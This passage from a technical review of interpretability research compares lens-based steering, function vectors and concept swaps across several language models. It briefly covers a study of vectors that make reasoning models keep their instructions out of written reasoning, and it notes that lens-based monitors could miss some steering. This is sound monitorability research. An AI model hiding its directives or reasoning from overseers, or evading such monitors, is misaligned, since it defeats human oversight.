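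The other methods included linear probes, steering vectors computed from example sentences, and sparse autoencoders, networks that split hidden states into many features for people or other models to label. For edits of the same size, the logit lens and tuned lens generally succeeded most often. The main exception was on Gemma-2-2B, where a method with directions trained specifically for steering did better. When the edited text was about as coherent as the unedited model's, the logit lens succeeded about 50 per cent of the time and the tuned lens about 60 per cent. Asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than any of the edits.

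The test favoured the lenses because it counted the same words that a lens edit makes more likely. The edit was also easy to overdo. At a size of 0.6, Gemma-2-2B continued a sentence about its next vacation with yoga retreats in Costa Rica. At 0.7, it gave "Yoga, Yoga, Yoga" as its favourite song and kept repeating the word. Even the smallest lens edits noticeably lowered coherence, and they did so more than small edits with the other methods. For broader topics, the researchers had to choose a set of words by hand, such as "Christ", "Allah" and "holy" for religion, and they couldn't make a lens edit for switching to French.

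They also found that the directions from sparse autoencoders were nearly perpendicular to those from the lenses, even when both kinds of edit succeeded on the same topic. Evidently, several unrelated directions can make a model say "coffee", so a direction that works isn't necessarily the one the model itself uses for coffee.

A later benchmark, *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), confirmed that prompting is hard to beat. It tested 500 concepts on two Gemma-2 models. A language model scored each response from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which were expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. Prompting averaged 0.89, steering vectors from the difference between average states 0.24, sparse autoencoders 0.17 and linear probes 0.10. The best method that edited hidden states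 with a single trained direction reached 0.54.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two models and also measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities. Some newer methods expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but all of those that edit hidden states had more side effects overall. Neither benchmark tested a lens direction, and one could not target many of their concepts, such as code with syntax errors, because those concepts have no token of their own.

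## Must a vector read as sensible words in order to steer?

Adding a word's own direction is one way to steer a model, but most steering vectors come from examples. A researcher runs the model on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, averages the hidden states of each set at some layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = average state with the property − average state without it

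The researcher then adds v, or a multiple of it, to the hidden states of new prompts. Suppose the states with the property are (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2), and the states without it are (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 2) and (2, 2), so their difference is v = (3, 0). The second number varies from prompt to prompt, but its average is the same in both sets, so the second number in v is 0.

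Any other systematic difference between the sets of examples stays in the vector. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) showed this with ten concepts from AXBENCH by drawing about 90 per cent of the examples from one group of topics. The resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and the steering score fell by 46 per cent. Subtracting the topic direction from the vectors restored the score.

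People often check a steering vector by reading it as words with the logit lens. They tend to trust a safety vector that reads as "cautious" and suspect that one that reads as fragments is broken. Two studies from April 2026 disagree about whether the logit lens can predict steering, but both mainly read the model's hidden states before adding any vector, rather than the vector itself.

### The case that readable answers predict steering

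Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, scores each layer by how often the lens already shows the right answer there:

accessibility at layer l = share of prompts for which the logit lens at layer l ranks the right answer first

Billa numbers Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers from 0. On short sums such as "2 + 5 =", the model scored 0 up to layer 19, 0.26 at layer 21 and 0.69 at layer 23.

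To test whether this score predicts steering, Billa wrote sets of prompts with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". To steer towards "Europe", Billa subtracted the average state on the Asia prompts from the average state on the Europe prompts, added the difference to the model's states on the Asia prompts, and measured how much the probability of "Europe" rose.

Billa did this for 24 pairs of answers on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On each model, pairs with higher peak accessibility across layers tended to show a larger rise, with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91. For the continents on Gemma-2-2B, accessibility reached 0.41 and steering raised the target's probability by 20 percentage points. "Ancient" and "modern" scored zero on both measures.

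The score also helped to choose a layer. On five broader tasks, including sums, geography and opposites, accessibility correlated with the effect of steering across layers, with coefficients of 0.63 to 0.92. In one demonstration, a vector from prompts about Paris and London made Gemma-2-2B continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". This worked at layer 22 but had no effect at layer 13, where accessibility was zero.

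The plain logit lens was better than the tuned lens at choosing which layer to steer. On four of the five tasks, it picked the best layer or one almost as good, whereas the tuned lens picked the best layer only for geography. On geography, the logit lens chose the last layer, where steering did almost nothing, and leaving that layer out fixed the mistake. Billa argues that the tuned lens did worse because the model never applies that lens's correction to an added vector.

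Having the information in the state isn't enough. A trained linear probe could classify the states with more than 93 per cent accuracy at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect. Billa also trained a small network at each layer to correct the hidden state before applying the lens. On prompts that continue a sequence, such as the days of the week, this network found 91 per cent of the answers at layer 5, while the lens alone found none until layer 18. Combining the two readings gives three regimes:

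| Small network finds the answer | Lens finds the answer | Billa's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No steering method can work |
| Yes | No | A difference of averages fails, but a nonlinear method may work |
| Yes | Yes | A difference of averages works |

The prediction in the top row is too strong, because the pushes towards "Tokyo" in Gemma-3-4B-it didn't depend on the model having represented that word. The middle row is also uncertain, because Billa leaves testing other steering methods to future work. A network trained on questions and answers may also learn to work out an answer that isn't yet in the state.

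The prediction in the bottom row is close to what one would expect from how Billa computes the vectors. If the lens can already read "Europe" in one set of states and "Asia" in the other, the difference between the sets should point towards the "Europe" direction. Adding that difference is then much like pushing the model towards "Europe", and Billa measures success by the probability of that same word. If the model hasn't yet represented the answer in the output's terms, the difference contains no such direction. A low score at an early layer therefore shows that the layer has no answer to extract, but it doesn't show that the layer can't be steered.

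The high correlations also depend partly on pairs that scored near zero on both measures. Among pairs with an accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.93 on three of the models, but it fell to about 0.5 on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, where only 9 and 12 pairs were left. Accessibility and steering also both increase with depth. After controlling for depth, the correlation across the layers of Gemma-2-2B was 0.51. When Billa compared the five broader tasks with one another, the correlation was only 0.18, which could easily be chance. Billa attributes this to differences in format and in the number of possible answers, but anyone choosing what to steer in practice will face the same kinds of differences.

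"Even" and "odd" are an exception. The lens ranked the right one first on 27 per cent of prompts, but steering changed the probability by less than one percentage point. Reading the vector itself would have predicted this failure, because "odd" was below 13,000th place in its word list. Across all the pairs, however, reading the vector predicted steering slightly less well than accessibility did. Billa also counts "he" and "she" as a failure, but the figures for that pair conflict, with a rise of about 1 point in one place and 15 in another.

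### Vectors that induce a task

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. After "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a model will usually answer "slow". A function vector is meant to have the same effect on a prompt without examples. In the original method, researchers average the outputs of selected attention heads (parallel attention computations within a layer) over many prompts with examples, then add up these averages (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, *Steering off Course*, 2025). A related method, the task vector, copies a whole hidden state from a prompt with examples. Da Silva and colleagues tried both methods on up to 36 models. Success varied widely, and many models improved little or not at all.

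*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) computed a function vector for each task. The model received 15 questions, each preceded by five solved examples, and then the same 15 questions without examples. The function vector is the difference between the average states at the last token in the two cases. Nadaf added it to the last token of new questions without examples, at strengths from 0.5 to 5. The 12 tasks included opposites, past tenses, capitals and the first letters of words, each in eight wordings. The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

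Nadaf had expected steering to fail wherever the lens couldn't find the answer. A pairing of task and model counted as steerable if the steered model answered more than 10 per cent of questions correctly. It counted as decodable if, at some layer of the unsteered run, the right answer was among the lens's top ten words on more than 10 per cent of questions.

| | Steerable | Not steerable |
|---|---|---|
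| Decodable | 58 | 3 |
| Not decodable | 10 | 1 |

Steering and the lens agreed in 59 of the 72 cases, and most of the exceptions went against Nadaf's expectation. The most striking exception was naming capitals with the base version of Llama. A vector added at layer 4 gave an accuracy of 0.88, while the lens never got above 0.056 at any of the 32 layers.

Nadaf describes function vectors as working best at layers 2 to 8, and answers as becoming readable only at layers 28 to 32. That description fits capitals and a few other cases, but averaged over tasks, the best layer for steering was between 11 and 21, depending on the model, and the first readable layer was typically 12 layers later. This is still a clear gap, which contradicts Billa's rule that a difference of averages can steer only where the lens can read the answer.

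### How much the ten cases show

The gap between 0.88 and 0.056 is less dramatic than it looks. The 0.88 comes from the best of the eight wordings, and the average is 0.665. The 0.056 comes from the last layer of the unsteered run, where the lens gives the model's own prediction. Without steering or examples, Llama answered only 8 per cent of these questions correctly, so the lens score is low mainly because the model wasn't about to name the capital.

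Nadaf also scored steering and the lens differently. Steering succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, usually five, whereas the lens had to show the answer's first token straight away. A continuation such as "the city of Paris" therefore counts for steering but not for the lens. The difference matters more in the three of the ten cases where the answer is a first letter. A single letter can easily turn up in three tokens of text, and a model that just repeated the word would probably pass.

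Another of the ten cases, naming a thing's category with the base version of Llama, reached 0.40 on its best wording but averaged 0.085, below Nadaf's threshold of 0.10. The three cases in the opposite cell are also weak. Two of them involve reversing a sentence's sentiment, and Nadaf checked only whether the state leaned towards the right one of two sentiments. Guessing would be right about half the time, far above the threshold.

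Nadaf made two checks to see whether a better method of reading the model's state would find the missing answers. The tuned-lens check started from 14 cases instead of 10 and made the answer readable in only one. But this tuned lens could only rescale each number in the state and add a constant to it, so unlike the original version it couldn't undo a rotation. That restriction seems to make a failure to find the answer less informative, since a weaker method will miss more of what is there, though Nadaf argues the opposite.

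The other check used a small network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, trained on states from some of the questions and tested on others. A control network was trained on the same states with the answers shuffled among the questions. The first network recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, counting only those where it clearly beat the control. For capitals with the base version of Llama, the right answer was among its top ten at layer 2 for 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 13 per cent for the control.

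Nadaf treats the other five cases as the strongest evidence that vectors can steer even when no reader finds the answer. Three of them are about the colours of objects. The task has only about eight colours, so a network can fit nearly all of them into its top ten without using any information about the object. The control network had the right answer in its top ten on 88 to 99 per cent of questions, which left the real network almost no room to do better. The real network could also miss answers that the plain lens found. On plurals with the base version of Gemma, it scored 0 and the lens scored 0.80, probably because the network had to produce words that had never appeared as answers in its training.

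A more basic problem is that both checks use unsteered runs. On "The color of a banana is", the unsteered model may not have moved any information about yellow to the last token. Once the function vector is added there, attention in later layers may bring that information in. So an answer that is absent before steering may still be readable afterwards.

### Reading the states after steering

Nadaf also ran the lens on the layers above the added vector, which is a better test of what steering does. With the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, the share of colour-task questions with the right answer in the lens's top ten rose from 0.01 to 0.92. That share rose by 0.9 or more on six other tasks, including opposites and plurals.

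Nadaf reports almost no change in Llama and Gemma on the tasks that were steerable but not decodable. On the capitals task, the highest reading after steering base Llama was 0.078. Nadaf concludes that function vectors in Mistral write answers into the states, while those in Llama and Gemma may work by redirecting attention or changing what the feedforward networks do, without leaving a readable trace.

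That explanation is incomplete, because if "Paris" had been the next token in most of the successful runs, the lens would have shown it at the last layer, however the vector worked. So either the capital usually came at least one token later, or the test looked for a different token from the one the model produced, such as one without a leading space. In either case, the low reading is weak evidence about how the vector worked inside the model.

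The differences between tasks also look more important than those between model families. On capitals, instruction-tuned Mistral had the same small increase of 0.078, and Nadaf acknowledges that the families don't divide strictly. In all six models, the answer tended to become more readable after steering on the tasks where steering worked better. The correlation was 0.84 for base Llama, close to the 0.88 for instruction-tuned Mistral. For instruction-tuned Gemma it was only 0.52, which could be chance with 12 tasks. The readings suggest that a successful function vector usually leads the later layers to produce an answer that the lens can show.

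Nadaf warns that people who use the lens to monitor a model could miss this kind of steering. That seems right for someone who reads only the vector or the layers just above it, but is less clear for someone who reads all the layers up to the output.

### Backtracking, risk and safety

Models trained to reason in writing often stop and reconsider, with a word such as "Wait". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for a vector that causes this backtracking in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They studied a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and used GPT-4o to mark where it backtracked. The vector was the model's average internal state shortly before these points minus its average state overall. It worked best when taken from about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the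 previous sentence.

Vectors from around layer 10 of 32 steered best. They could even come from the original Llama, running on the same text. Such a vector made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but the logit lens didn't decode it as "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers decoded as those words but steered less well.

The same vector had no such effect on the original Llama. This suggests that the reasoning model's later layers learned to respond to the vector, and that it doesn't simply raise the score of "Wait" through the skip connections. The vector is probably only part of the mechanism, because Ward and colleagues found its direction in many places where the model didn't backtrack, and some backtracking occurred without it. Random noise also made the model write "Wait" somewhat more often, though much less than the vector did.

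Risk and safety vectors were easier to read. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B to consistently choose either the risky or the safe option, without labelling the options as such. Afterwards, the model could describe itself as risky or safe. The researchers had trained only a small add-on to one layer, and it added nearly the same direction to every token they examined, so they could extract that direction and use it as a steering vector.

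At layer 22, the top ten words for the safety vector included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and a Chinese word for "reduce", though the tenth was "clarinet". Wang and colleagues checked the top words for layers 20 to 29 by hand and found many related to risk or safety. The share of such words fell roughly as the training became less effective in higher layers, which fits Billa's view that readability and steering go together. The vectors that Wang and colleagues trained directly, without the add-on, had fewer related words but still many.

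The same method gave unreadable vectors for two other tasks. In one, the model learned a numerical function, such as 3x + 2, under a made-up name. In the other, it learned which real city a code name stood for. Adding a vector to the name allowed the model to describe the function or answer questions about the city. The best layer was 2 for the function and 15 for Tokyo. Retraining the function vector from different random starting points gave vectors with low cosine similarity to one another, so a vector can enable the model to describe a function without being the model's only direction for it.

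In *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models*, Shi, Tifft and Xing (2026) also found a vector that becomes readable in later layers. They computed it from prompts that did or didn't tell a model to keep its instructions out of its written reasoning. The vector read as coherent words, such as "system", only from about layer 30 of 62. They steered at layer 44, where the vector was already readable, so their result doesn't show whether the unreadable vectors from earlier layers would have worked.

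### Naming an answer or setting an operation

Billa and Nadaf subtract different averages. In a toy model, the last token's state has three numbers, which represent the task of naming a capital, the answer Paris and the answer Tokyo, in that order. With examples in the prompt, the state at an early layer represents the task but not yet the answer, so it is (1, 0, 0) for both France and Japan. At a late layer, the state also represents the answer, so it is (1, 1, 0) for France and (1, 0, 1) for Japan. Without examples, all the states are (0, 0, 0).

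| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Paris prompts minus Tokyo prompts, all with examples | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, −1) |
| Prompts with examples minus prompts without | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0.5) |

The top row corresponds to Billa's method, which cancels out the task and leaves the answer, once the model has found it. This vector should read as "Paris" in a late layer, but there is nothing to extract from an early layer. The bottom row corresponds to Nadaf's method, which keeps the task and averages out the answers. With 15 countries instead of two, each capital would contribute only a fifteenth of the average.

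A function vector can't read as the right answer, because the same vector has to produce "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan. It also has to be added early enough for later layers to find the capital. Nadaf checked the top 50 words for each function vector and found that only 0.3 to 3.5 per cent, depending on the model, were right answers to any of the task's questions. The vector for past tenses gave fragments such as "deo" and "aber". This supports the view that function vectors represent an operation, but one would expect few right answers anyway, given how Nadaf computed the vectors. It would be more informative to know whether the vector for capitals reads as "capital" or "city". Even if it doesn't, the reason may be that the logit lens works poorly in such early layers, and neither study tried the J-lens.

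So the two sets of results are compatible, although the general claims aren't. Readability predicts steering when the vector names the answer that the model should give next, but a vector that sets an operation can steer without being readable. Backtracking and the numerical functions both fit this distinction.

The Tokyo vector doesn't fit, since it names a city but doesn't read as sensible words. But Wang and colleagues added it at the code name, and the model had to use it later to answer a question. Lining up with the right word's unembedding direction seems necessary only when the added vector raises that word's score directly through the skip connections, not when later layers must first turn the vector into something else. The pushes on photographs of dogs in GLM-5.2 also suggest this, since only the J-lens direction for "cat" worked there.

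One could test this by computing both kinds of vector on one model, using the same questions about capitals, and adding each vector to one layer at a time. The "Paris" vector should start to work at about the layer where the lens first shows the capitals, and the function vector should work best well before that layer. Success with the function vector would also reveal more about the model's computation. Adding the "Paris" vector produces "Paris" whatever the country, but the model must still find the answer when given the function vector, because the right capital differs for each country.

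## Does replacing one concept with another change what the model computes next?

Pushing the last token's hidden state towards "Tokyo" makes a model output "Tokyo" even if its later layers do nothing. To test whether later layers compute with a concept, researchers replace a concept that the model uses to work out its answer. For example, when the prompt asks for the capital of France, they can replace France with Japan in the hidden state at "France". If the model then outputs "Tokyo", the later layers have looked up Japan's capital, unless the vector for Japan already contained some of the direction for Tokyo.

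There are two ways to replace a concept. A swap changes only the part of the state that lies along the old word's direction, and requires only the directions of the two words. A copy replaces the whole state with the one from the same place in another prompt, such as the same question about Japan. The copy brings in everything the model had computed at that token, so it gives an idea of the best result to expect from a swap.

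### Two definitions of a swap

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines a swap as an exchange of coordinates. Suppose that Texas has the direction (1, 0), California has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the state is (3, 1). The first step is to write the state as a mixture of the two directions:

(3, 1) = 2.25 × (1, 0) + 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8)

The state's coordinates are therefore 2.25 for Texas and 1.25 for California. Exchanging them gives

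1.25 × (1, 0) + 2.25 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 1.8)

In a real model, two directions can't reproduce the whole state. The pseudoinverse finds the mixture that comes closest. If V is the matrix with the two directions as its columns, V⁺ its pseudoinverse, and σ the operation that exchanges two numbers, then

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The part of the state perpendicular to both directions does not change. A swap at double strength makes twice the change, moving (3, 1) to (2.2, 2.6) in the example.

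Using dot products as the coordinates would be simpler, but it would count the overlap between the directions twice. The state (3, 1) has a dot product of 3 with Texas and 2.6 with California. Mixing the directions in those amounts gives (4.56, 2.08), which is much longer than the original state. If we exchanged the dot products by subtracting 0.4 of Texas and adding 0.4 of California, the state would become (2.84, 1.32), and Texas would still score higher, at 2.84 against 2.76. The correct exchange swaps the two original scores, giving California 3 and Texas 2.6.

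Zahedi and colleagues use a different rule in MicroLens. They remove the old word and then insert the new one in proportion:

h′ = h − (h · d_o) d_o + s |h · d_o| d_n

Here d_o and d_n are the directions of the old and new words, scaled to length 1, and s is the strength. In the example, removing Texas leaves (0, 1). With s = 1, the rule then adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (1.8, 3.4), where California scores 3.8 and Texas 1.8. Even at the lowest strength, this is a bigger change than the exchange makes. The MicroLens experiments use strengths of 2 and 4.

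Wang and Reid (2026) point out in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* that the exchange is a reflection, so it doesn't always move the state towards the new word. If a state already contains more California than Texas, the exchange gives it more Texas. Applying the exchange to (2.6, 1.8) gives (3, 1) again. This matters when researchers edit several layers in a row, because the skip connections carry the edited state upwards and a second exchange could undo the first. Gurnee and colleagues call their swaps "clamped", which probably means that they hold the coordinates at their exchanged values instead of exchanging them again at every layer.

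### Replacing a country at its own token

Zahedi and colleagues tested swaps on Gemma-3-4B-it with the same prompts they used for pushes, editing one token at one layer. For example, they replaced France with Japan at the "France" token with s = 2, and counted a success if the model answered "Tokyo". They did the same for products and the companies that make them.

They also ran the two-step questions about Dallas and other cities, swapping the state or country at the city's token with s = 4. The prompt doesn't mention the state or country.

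| What they replaced | J-lens direction | Logit-lens direction | Copying the whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country, to change the capital | 73% (layer 20) | 2% | 99% |
| Product, to change the company | 45% (layer 21) | 16% | 95% |
| US state, at the city token | 92% (layer 21) | 38% | about the same as the J-lens |
| Country, at the city token | 98% (layer 18) | 25% | about the same as the J-lens |

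The logit lens figures in the first two rows come from the layers where the J-lens did best. Random edits of the same size as the J-lens swap succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time on the tasks in those rows and never on the two-step questions.

The J-lens direction did better than the unembedding direction for replacing a concept, though it did worse for pushes. This makes sense because a change at "France" can affect the answer only through later tokens, and the J-lens direction is fitted partly to effects on later tokens.

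However, the comparison also depends on how much of the new word each swap inserts, which is proportional to how much of the old word is present along the swap's direction. If the activation at "Dallas" has little "Texas" along the unembedding direction at layer 21, the logit-lens swap will insert little "California". This could explain some of that swap's failures, since the logit lens typically doesn't show the U.S. state at the city token until layer 22. Inserting equal amounts along both directions would show how many of the failures it explains.

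The successful edits were small. The J-lens swaps on the first two tasks moved the state by 1 to 5 per cent of its length, compared with 100 per cent for the pushes. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, which suggests that the edit was too weak rather than that it broke something. On a separate set of 20 pairs, the swap had 79 per cent of the effect of copying at the same layer for capitals, and 62 per cent for companies.

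On the two-step questions, swapping the city (Dallas for Oakland) worked less well than swapping the state. The city swap produced the new capital in 65 per cent of the US cases and 85 per cent of the others. By the middle layers, the answer seems to depend more on the representation of Texas in the "Dallas" column than on the representation of Dallas. This is good evidence for the two-step route, because if the model had memorised "Dallas, capital, Austin", changing the city should affect its answer more than changing the state.

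### The handoff

All the swaps at "France" and similar tokens stopped working after layer 21 or 22, a point Zahedi and colleagues call the handoff. By then, attention has carried the information used at later tokens out of the "France" column, and later changes to that column cannot affect the answer.

Copying in a state from another prompt, at one layer after another, is a simple way to find where information about a subject moves to the last token. In one prompt about Russia, the state at "Russia" was replaced with the state from the same prompt about Japan. When the replacement was made at any layer up to 21, the model answered "Tokyo". From layer 22 on, it answered "Moscow", even though the state at "Russia" now came from the Japan prompt. Earlier work by Geva and others also found that attention moves facts about a subject to the last token at particular layers.

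On the two-step questions, the handoff came slightly later. Copying the state at the city token from the Oakland prompt changed the answer only up to layer 24, and copying the state at the last token changed it only from layer 25 on.

Swapping Texas for California at "is" after the handoff rarely produced the new capital, even though both lenses can read Texas there. It worked in at most 8 per cent of the US cases and 22 per cent of the others. On the Dallas question, the model answered "California" because the swap changed the word it was about to say without changing what it was computing.

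Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the Texas at "Dallas", and that the Texas at "is" plays no part. That is plausible, but the copies show that the state at "is" contained something decisive by layer 25, about two layers before the J-lens typically shows the capital. It may have been the capital in a form that the lens can't read at that layer. It may also have been Texas along a direction other than its J-lens direction, which the swap would have missed.

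### Words with many meanings

Swapping directions almost always failed on the other two tasks from the push experiments, giving the opposite of a word and translating a word into French. Even at the best layer, the J-lens swap succeeded for no pairs on opposites and 1 per cent on translation. Swapping unembedding directions succeeded for 6 and 7 per cent. Copying the word's whole state succeeded for 80 and 88 per cent, so the word was in the state and the model used it.

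The J-lens doesn't detect these words at their own tokens, as the earlier readings showed, so a swap built from its directions has nothing useful to exchange. To check this, Zahedi and colleagues copied the state of one country over another's at layer 12 and listed the words whose J-lens scores rose most. The new country was among the top five in 65 per cent of cases. For words from the antonym task, the new word ranked only about 1,100th, and in the translation task about 2,100th. Across 100 pairs, the worse the J-lens ranked the old word at its own token, the less the swap resembled the copy, with a rank correlation of −0.62.

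As with the readings, they blame the words' many meanings, whose effects partly cancel out in the J-lens's average. The state settles on one meaning only at around layer 16. That leaves only a few layers in which the J-lens can detect the word before the handoff to later tokens.

One pair out of 100 fell within this window. The model gives "due" as the opposite of "undue", and swapping "undue" for "rural" made it answer "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20 and at strength 4. At layer 12 the J-lens showed only formatting tokens for both words, and by layer 21 information about "undue" had already reached the later tokens. "Comfortable" had no such window, because the J-lens first ranked it in the top five at layer 23, after information about it had reached the later tokens.

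By itself, a failed swap is therefore weak evidence about whether a model uses a concept. The evidence is stronger if the lens can show the word at the edited token and the edit comes before the handoff.

### Swaps throughout a prompt

Anthropic's swaps on its Claude models are broader. Gurnee and colleagues exchange the J-lens coordinates of two words at every token of the prompt and over a range of layers, so they don't need to know where the model stores the concept or when the model passes it on. However, a successful swap doesn't show which token mattered.

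Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Replacing the concept "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer to "6", although the prompt stayed the same.

Another example involved planning ahead for a rhyme. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The model changed "coming" to "morning" before it reached the rhyme, which is hard to explain if the swap only made the model more likely to write "light".

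In the Chinese antonym prompt, swapping the English words "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" also changed the answer, from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). This strengthens the case that the English words in the middle layers have a role in the computation. An English word could appear in a lens because its row in the unembedding matrix has a large norm, but that wouldn't explain why swapping the word changes the Chinese answer to match.

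To see how often such swaps work, the researchers wrote 50 two-step questions and picked each replacement at random from the same category as the original concept. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top prediction in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the answer itself is easier. When Sonnet was asked to think of a sport and name it, it answered soccer, and swapping soccer for rugby made it answer rugby. Across 14 categories, the new word reached the model's top five predictions in 88 per cent of trials. But this test is closer to steering, because the model only has to say the word that the researchers put in.

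The J-lens has directions only for single tokens, so it can't swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven. For names longer than one token, Gurnee and colleagues built directions from examples. They had Claude write short passages that would naturally continue with the word, each stopping just before it. They averaged the states at the end of these passages, subtracted the average for all words, and multiplied the result by the inverse of the states' covariance matrix. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". After they used these directions to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, it answered "German". They tried 112 swaps, 59 of them with names longer than one token. The J-lens did much worse on these longer names, while the directions built from examples worked about equally well for all lengths.

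### One swap for many questions

If a model keeps France in a form that many later computations can use, the same swap should change the answer to any question about France. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with 16 questions, four each about countries (such as a country's capital, language or continent), months, animals and number words. Each category had four words, which gives 12 ways to replace one word with another, and so 16 × 12 = 192 trials in total. In these trials, the word itself was in the prompt, and the swap for each pair of words was the same for every question.

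The right new answer came first in 76 of the 192 trials, or 40 per cent. At double strength, it came first in 101. The ordinary swap worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries, so a single J-lens direction for China worked for questions about its capital, language and continent. The swap worked in none of the 48 trials for number words and only rarely for animals, with months in between. When a swap failed, the model usually gave its original answer, but the new one often appeared further down the list. This and the improvement at double strength suggest that many of the swaps were too weak.

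Success also depended on how strongly the old word was present before the edit. The researchers measured this by the cosine between the hidden state and the word's J-lens direction, averaged over the word's token and the token where the model answers. Countries had the highest cosines and number words the lowest, and swaps changed the output more when the cosine was high. This follows partly from the definition of a swap, since exchanging two small coordinates changes little. So the result doesn't show that the model uses number words less. It may use them along directions that the J-lens doesn't find, or it may handle small numbers by a different kind of computation. Gurnee and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

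### Swaps and ablations with different lenses

The Gemma results already favoured the J-lens for changing facts. Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses on Claude, in two ways.

The first comparison measured how much the model's predictions changed after an ablation, which here means removing the component of the state along each lens's direction for a known intermediate concept. On two-step questions, ablating the J-lens direction changed the predictions about twice as much, in KL divergence, as ablating the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction.

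That is weaker evidence than it seems, because a word's J-lens direction is by definition the one that most affects the word's score on average. Removing it should therefore change the output more, whether or not the model was using the concept to work out the answer. The KL divergence also doesn't distinguish a change toward the expected answer from disruption.

The second comparison, which uses swaps, mostly avoids this problem because a swap counts as a success only if the model gives the answer that fits the new concept. The J-lens directions again succeeded substantially more often than those of the other two lenses on all three sizes of Claude.

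The tuned lens was the best at predicting the next token but had no advantage in either test. It finds any signal that indicates the answer, and changing that signal doesn't necessarily change the answer.

An ablation is more informative if one also removes the direction of an unrelated word for comparison. Wang and Reid (2026) did this on Qwen3.6-27B in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. After they removed the J-lens direction of the word that the question was about, the model still gave 72 per cent of its correct answers. After they removed the direction of an unrelated word, it gave all of them, so the loss depended on which word they removed. Most answers may have survived the first removal because the model also stores the word along other directions, or because it can work out the answer without the word.

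### How far the results carry over to other models

In the same study, Wang and Reid repeated the swaps on Qwen, using a version that moves the old word's dot product to the new word. This changed the answer on 52 per cent of 90 two-step questions, and on 42 per cent of the 192 trials that reuse one swap for several questions. Both figures are close to those from Claude. Without any edit, Qwen answered only 63 per cent of the two-step questions correctly, so in some of the failures it probably couldn't have answered the new question either.

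This problem is much worse in small models. Wang and Reid found that exchanging coordinates in Pythia-2.8B gave the right new answer on only 5 of 90 two-step questions, though Pythia answered only 19 of them correctly without an edit. They also tried a stronger edit, which always moves the state from the old concept towards the new one. It made the models they tested more likely to name the new concept when asked for an example of a category. On two-step questions, however, the models often said the new concept instead of the answer that follows from it. For example, "Newton" would be wrong if the question needed Newton's first name. Gemma made the same kind of mistake when it answered "California" after the swap at the last token.

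Later layers can also undo a swap in another of the models, Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times in a row. Wang and Reid again reused one swap for several questions. The swap succeeded in 38 per cent of trials when they held it through the second, third and fourth passes, compared with 21 to 29 per cent when they applied it during only one pass.

When a swap in the second pass failed, the new answer typically rose to 7th place by the end of that pass. By the end of the fourth, it had dropped to 44th and the original answer was back in first place. The prompt still named the original concept, and the later passes had evidently recomputed the original answer from it. A swap in the fourth pass alone came too late, because the original answer was already in first place when that pass began.

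Ordinary models may also restore the old concept within a single pass. If a researcher replaces Texas at an early layer of the "Dallas" column, the state still contains Dallas, and the next layers could retrieve Texas again. This might be why the best layers for swaps in Gemma came shortly before the handoff, when few layers remained to restore the old concept. Zahedi and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but one could read the "Dallas" column after an early swap to see whether Texas returns.

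### English words in code, images and sounds

Unembedding directions did poorly in the swaps above, but Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had some success with them in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They hypothesize that a model's middle layers represent inputs with similar meanings in similar ways, whether the input is text, code, an image or a sound. If so, the logit lens should show English words for all of these inputs in a model trained mainly on English. To test whether the model uses these representations, they edited them using the unembedding directions of English words.

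For code, they used the Python function "range", which produces a series of numbers. A programmer can write range(5), which gives only the end of the series, or range(0, 5), which also gives the start. They took 159 places where a program used the short form. At the opening bracket, they took the unembedding row of "start" minus that of "end", multiplied it by a constant, and added the result to Llama-2's state at layer 17. As they raised the constant, the model switched to the long form in up to 67 per cent of cases.

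This is more informative than a push towards "Tokyo", even though both edits were at the token just before the answer. The model wrote the number 0 rather than "start", and 0 is what a programmer would put there.

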